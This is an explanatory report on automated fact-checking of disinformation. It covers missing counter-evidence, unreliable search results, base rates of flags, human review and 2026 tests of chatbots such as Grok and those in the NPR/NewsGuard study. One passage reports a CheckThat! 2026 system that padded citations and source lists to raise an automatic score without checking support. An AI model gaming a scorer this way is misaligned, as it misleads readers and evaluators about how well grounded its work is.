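- The documents contradict the report.
- The report is false.
- Whoever spread the report meant to deceive.

An NLI model can help with only the first two, because it compares a claim with a text. To conclude that the report is false, someone also has to establish that the documents are right. The comparison doesn't reveal intent either. Suppose a propaganda outlet publishes a sentence about the monastery, and a reader who believes it posts the same sentence. The claim and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the verdict should be the same, although only the outlet intended to deceive. This difference in intent separates disinformation, which is deliberate, from misinformation, which includes honest mistakes.

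Verifiers with two labels can't separate claims that the sources contradict from claims that the sources neither support nor contradict. A defensible flag would include which of the two the checker found, in which sources and on what date.

### False claims that nothing refutes

For many new false stories, a checker can't reach a stronger verdict than "not supported". Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Credible sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but nobody had a reason to write that vaccine makers would *not* kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it relied on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. An NLI model that found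 a page about squalene should label the claim neutral.

To see how common such cases are, the researchers took 100 false claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They dropped 25 that text-based checking can't handle, such as manipulated images and scam web pages, and read the full fact-checks of the other 75.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Needs the claim's source? | Claims | Share |
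|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the claimant's reasoning | yes | 35 | 46.7% |
| The source isn't credible, for example satire | yes | 14 | 18.7% |
| Evidence that contradicts the claim directly | no | 20 | 26.7% |
| No trusted evidence supports the claim | no | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | no | 1 | 1.3% |

In about two thirds of the cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. One false claim said that a protest in Holland was against COVID-19 measures, when it was against gas extraction. A report about the gas protest refutes this claim only if the checker knows that both texts describe the same event, because otherwise both protests could have happened. A program that has only the words of the claim can't determine that the event is the same, since the two descriptions don't match.

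Glockner and colleagues also examined whether the evidence in 16 datasets was sufficient for the verdict and free of leaked evidence, meaning material that existed only because someone had already checked the claim. In six datasets, including SciFact, the false claims weren't real misinformation. For example, researchers or players of a game had derived them from true claims, which guaranteed that counter-evidence existed. The other ten contain real misinformation, but none met both conditions. Two had sufficient evidence but took it from the fact-checks themselves, five had insufficient evidence but no leaks, and three had evidence that was both insufficient and leaked. In MultiFC, the largest of those three, an automatic search found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the false claims.

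AVeriTeC, released a year later, partly addresses this criticism through its date limit and its test of whether the evidence is sufficient. Its question-and-answer format also allows questions about where a claim came from. But the benchmark contains only claims that professionals had already investigated, so a checker may find less evidence about a new story.

The 26.7% figure comes from 75 claims, so its margin is wide, roughly 18% to 38%. It may also be too low, because the researchers recorded the main strategy in each fact-check, and journalists who refuted a claim through its source may not have needed direct counter-evidence that was available. The sample covers two English-language organisations, which choose claims for their prominence and possible harm. Even if the true share were twice as high, nearly half of such claims would still lack direct counter-evidence.

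### Working without counter-evidence

A checker can still treat a claim's absence from other sources as a warning sign, as with five of the 75 claims. This works best when a true story would have left other evidence, as the killing of half a million sharks surely would. It works badly for breaking news and local events, where a true report may also have only one source for the first few hours.

Another option is to look for the claim's source instead of evidence against it. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* cites the missing-evidence problem as the reason for its task on scientific claims. A social media post might say that a Stanford study shows vaccines don't work, without a link, and the system has to find the study in a collection of papers. NLI is much more useful once the study is found, because the post rests its claim on that paper and a neutral verdict is enough to show that the post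 misreports it. However, the task covers only posts that refer to a paper in the collection.

False stories also recur, and according to *Fact-Checking with Contextual Narratives* (2025), deployed systems commonly match new claims against a library of claims that people have already checked. An old fact-check is the right evidence for this purpose, though it would count as leakage in a test of novel claims. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a study by Morgan Wack and other researchers in which AI models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. The second figure is higher than the 2022 analysis would suggest, but credible reports may have existed without a certified fact-check, and models can also reject a story because it is implausible.

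Current chatbots sometimes reason about sources too, which goes beyond NLI. When researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The fact-checkers did something similar in most of the 75 cases.

### Evidence that is false or one-sided

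A search can also return pages that repeat the false claim. Glockner and colleagues read the evidence for 100 false MultiFC claims for which their automatic search had found no leaks. For 40 of them, some of the evidence supported the claim, and for 35 of those the supporting evidence was misinformation. The other five claims had become true later. For a verifier that treats its sources as reliable, "supported" would have been the correct verdict on all 40.

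This is most likely where reliable coverage is thin. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues that propaganda from Russia, China and Iran exploits such gaps and that chatbots then repeat it. People can also publish false pages to influence automated checkers, so agreement among several pages is weak evidence if they come from the same campaign.

How often checkers use bad sources varies by system and subject. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most of the sources the assistants cited were highly credible. Perplexity did best, with about 86% credible and 0.7% non-credible sources. GPT-4o's rate of non-credible sources was the highest on the war between Russia and Ukraine, a subject where someone looking for disinformation would especially want good sources. Answers can also vary with the language of the question. NPR cites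 a study in *Nature* that found models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

Selective articles present the opposite problem, because their evidence is sound. Suppose an article lists every accident on the Marlby bridge since it reopened but omits that there were twice as many before the repairs. Each sentence is accurate, so the checker accepts the article and doesn't flag a campaign that spreads it to discredit the county. To detect this, a checker must search for what the article omits. The AVeriTeC systems had a label for cherry-picking but almost never used it correctly.

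Many misleading articles mix accurate material with a few alterations. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite real news articles into misleading ones, then had an AI agent with web search check them. The agent found support for between 25% and 83% of the claims in the rewritten articles, depending on how the researchers had obtained the articles, compared with about 96% in the originals. A checker that scores an article by its share of supported claims would give the best-preserved ones 83%, which is hard to distinguish from the score of an honest article on a subject with patchy coverage.

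### What a flag is worth when false articles are rare

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a platform checks 10,000 articles and that 2% of them, or 200, are false. The checker accepts 89.1% of sound texts and catches 66.6% of unsound ones, the average rates on LLM-AggreFact of Reader A, one of the commercial models inside GauntletScore. Then

$$200 \times 0.666 \approx 133, \qquad 9{,}800 \times (1 - 0.891) \approx 1{,}068$$

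The checker flags about 1,201 articles, of which about 133 (11%) are false, and misses the other 67 false articles. A flagged article is therefore still probably accurate. But flagged articles are false more than five times as often as articles in general, so the flags are useful for choosing which articles to examine, though they don't prove that an article is false.

The result depends heavily on how many false articles there were to begin with:

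| Share of false articles | Flagged | False among the flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,201 | 133 | 11% |
| 10% | 1,647 | 666 | 40% |
| 50% | 3,875 | 3,330 | 86% |

The last row is plausible if the checker handles only texts that somebody already doubts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests in which users of X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post was true. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a definite verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with about four fifths of a sample of its true and false verdicts. The same checker would therefore be far more trustworthy when people ask it about suspicious posts than when it filters every post.

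A stricter threshold also helps, but more false articles get through. On AggreFact-CNN, whose claims are whole news summaries, Reader A accepted 97.4% of the sound texts and caught 36.8% of the unsound ones. At those rates, if 2% of 10,000 articles were false, it would flag about 328. Of those, 74 (22%) would be false, and it would miss the other 126 false articles.

### Why the measured rates may not carry over

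LLM-AggreFact supplies the document for each claim, but a platform has to find that document itself. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when Pavlíček and colleagues moved from small annotated collections to full ones. Most LLM-AggreFact claims are also shorter than an article, and each additional sentence adds another chance of a false alarm.

Benchmark claims also differ from disinformation. Language models wrote nearly all the claims in LLM-AggreFact, and their typical error is a detail that doesn't match the source, whereas someone spreading a false story may have no source at all. Benchmarks made from fact-checkers' archives have another bias, because fact-checkers mostly select claims they expect to be false. Wack and Warren cite a 2023 count in which "true" or "mostly true" verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes'. The few true claims in such collections are ones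 that somebody found worth doubting, so they don't represent ordinary accurate news.

This could raise or lower the error rates. An ordinary report of a football match should be easier to confirm than a disputed statistic, provided that the checker finds a second report. An exclusive story may have no second report, and the checker would then flag it because nothing confirms it. A platform can measure the error rates on its own material by having people check a random sample of both flagged and accepted articles. Checking only the flagged articles shows how many flags are wrong but misses the false articles that were accepted.

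Glockner and colleagues warn that malicious authors could design claims to get the opposite of the correct verdict, which would make a false story seem verified or discredit a true one. No benchmark with a fixed set of claims measures this kind of adaptation.

### When a person reviews each flag

In the illustration, human reviewers would have to examine 1,201 articles to find 133 false ones, or about nine articles for each false one. At two hours per article, this would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of work for one person. If the reviewers judged 95% of the articles correctly, they would uphold about 127 of the correct flags and 53 of the wrong ones, and 70% of the published flags would be correct instead of 11%. They would still miss the 67 false articles the checker accepted, because they would examine only flagged articles.

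Human review changes what a flag can mean. A reviewer can ask the author where a story came from, judge whether the sources are reliable, and sometimes find out who is behind a campaign. The reviewer can then flag a claim as "false", or even "disinformation", based on information the verifier didn't have. That benefit disappears if the reviewer only confirms that the cited passage says what the checker reported. A false source would pass such a review, and so would a flag that points to the wrong sentence.

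### What systems do in 2025 and 2026

Research pipelines increasingly return an annotated text instead of just a label. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their checker from an earlier concept for annotating disinformation. The software splits a suspect text into claims, keeps those worth checking and passes them to several detectors with different weaknesses. Only one detector searches for evidence. A final step merges the results into a verdict with cited evidence and a rationale. The concept's only test was a trial run of four detectors on 300 FEVER claims, which doesn't show that the method recognises disinformation.

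CheckThat! 2026 added a task in which systems write the article that fact-checkers publish at the end of their work, given the claim, the evidence and the professionals' verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes the entry that came third of nine, with a mean score of 0.428 against 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. Nearly all of the gain came from covering more of the supplied evidence (0.902 against 0.329). The system achieved this partly by adding a sentence that listed empty or unusable sources, and by appending citations for sources it had mentioned but not cited. The researchers acknowledge that these steps serve the automatic scorer and don't check that a source supports the sentence it follows, so an article full of citations can look better grounded than it is.

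The volume of material puts pressure on all of this. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. Huang and colleagues tested how hard such material is to screen. They had seven language models write misleading articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, finance and public safety, for a planned total of 5,880. An AI judge, which they calibrated against two human annotators, rated each usable article from 1 to 5 on five questions:

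- How many specific, checkable claims does it contain?
- How much harm could it do if people believed it?
- How authoritative do its sources look?
- How closely does it resemble real journalism?
- How much work would it take to verify?

The rating for authoritative-looking sources was almost unrelated to the share of claims that the fact-checking agent could support. Invented articles often named real institutions, such as government agencies, alongside invented experts. An editor would therefore learn little about whether an article is true by checking whether it cites recognisable bodies. The rating for effort was more useful, since articles rated as harder to verify had more claims on which the agent found insufficient evidence.

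Checking an article with the agent cost 17.9 cents on average, and writing one cost 1.45 cents. Depending on the model that wrote the article, checking cost 3.6 to 169 times as much as writing. This imbalance matters less than the cost of human review. At the average price, checking the 10,000 articles in the illustration would cost about $1,800, far less than having people review the 1,201 flags. The agent was also a general-purpose one, and web search fees made up about two thirds of its cost. Human attention is the scarcer resource, and polished false articles use it up when they seem worth checking.

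X has both automated verdicts and flags written by users. Grok replies to most users who ask it about a post, usually within seconds, though at busy times it now answers only paying subscribers. Users write Community Notes, and a note appears beneath a post only if other contributors rate it helpful. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 15.6% had received a note and 3.3% displayed one. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes stating that a questioned post was *not* misleading, but the platform's rules don't allow these to be displayed.

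Grok's verdicts come with little evidence. In its answers, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Its accuracy is also hard to measure. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, so Grok looks about as good as a professional. But because professionals often disagree on whether a real post is true, a platform that wants to publish flags has no undisputed answers to check them against.

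### Two tests of chatbots in 2026

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks online falsehoods, tested how everyday chatbots and search engines handle state propaganda. They took 15 false narratives that had spread since December 2025 and served the interests of Russia, China or Iran. For each, they wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

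An answer counted as a debunk if it opened with an accurate reply or challenged the false premise, analysed the story or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the chatbots' answers did this. Abu-Fadel reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed to challenge the story at all. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%), where the only relevant links repeated the false story. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did, and Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared.

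The comparison favours the chatbots, though less firmly than the percentages suggest. All the questions come from 15 stories, so the answers aren't independent, and a page of links fails in different ways from a written answer. Roughly 33 answers were muddled, falling between the 12 complete failures and the clean debunks. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph. Google objected that the questions were rare ones and that many of the failed responses still contained useful context and links.

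Full Fact (2026) published a much less favorable analysis in August, in which several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. The errors named in its headline were about AI-generated images, wars and royal fallings-out.

The two results are compatible. Finding that several models gave misinformation doesn't show how often they do so. In NPR's test, about 45 of 180 answers fell short of a clean debunk, so anyone who looked for such answers would find plenty. NPR's questions were also text about political events, while some of Full Fact's concerned AI-generated images, where the checker must work out whether a picture is genuine. A year earlier, Full Fact's *Fact check* had reported that Google's AI overviews misdescribed screenshots from misleading videos about wars and a plane crash.

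Timing may explain another part. NewsGuard had written fact-checks of all 15 narratives, and some debunks may already have been online when NPR asked. The gap between 93% and 76% in the research by Wack and others is consistent with this. Chatbots tend to do better after a fact-check is published, so they are probably weakest in the first days of a story, when a flag would be most useful. A published check doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though, since models gave misinformation to Full Fact both before and after it had written about the claims.

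Results from 2025 were worse. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled in a year, as they declined fewer questions and gained web access. A trend is hard to establish, though, because NewsGuard's monthly benchmark used different questions from the NPR test. In *CANDY* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, rewording claims as questions significantly reduced invented content in the models' explanations. Among 500 flawed explanations inspected for each model, all about plausible-sounding misinformation, over 60% had accepted it as fact. Full Fact is now building *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, a public and auditable test of leading models, which could show how often they make such errors.

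### How readers respond

Experiments summarised by Wack and Warren show that corrections reduce belief in false claims, and that warning labels reduce both belief and sharing. But when researchers labelled some false headlines in a 2020 experiment, participants rated the unlabelled ones as more accurate. In the illustration above, flagging the other articles would make the 67 false articles that the checker missed seem more credible.

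Flags can also make readers too suspicious. In survey experiments published in 2024, fact-checks, media literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. This matters because readers already err in that direction. A meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. The 1,068 accurate articles that the checker flagged would lose the most credibility.

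Telling readers that a doubted story is accurate may therefore do as much good as flagging a false one. Confirmation can strengthen belief in accurate information, and participants in a four-country experiment were more willing to engage with corrections framed as confirmations than with refutations. Readers also seem to expect both kinds of verdict. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok judges a claim true, the median answer was between 45% and 54%. At the rates in the illustration, a checker that confirmed every article it accepted would endorse 8,799 articles, fewer than 1% of them false. These confirmations would be honest only if worded as "these sources agree", because acceptance means no more than that.

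All these experiments concern labels and corrections in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how readers respond to verdicts they know come from a machine. Readers might trust such a verdict less than a journalist's, or trust it too much because it looks impartial. Either response would change the effects of the 1,068 wrong flags and the 67 missing ones. A platform can find out how its readers respond only by testing its labels on them.
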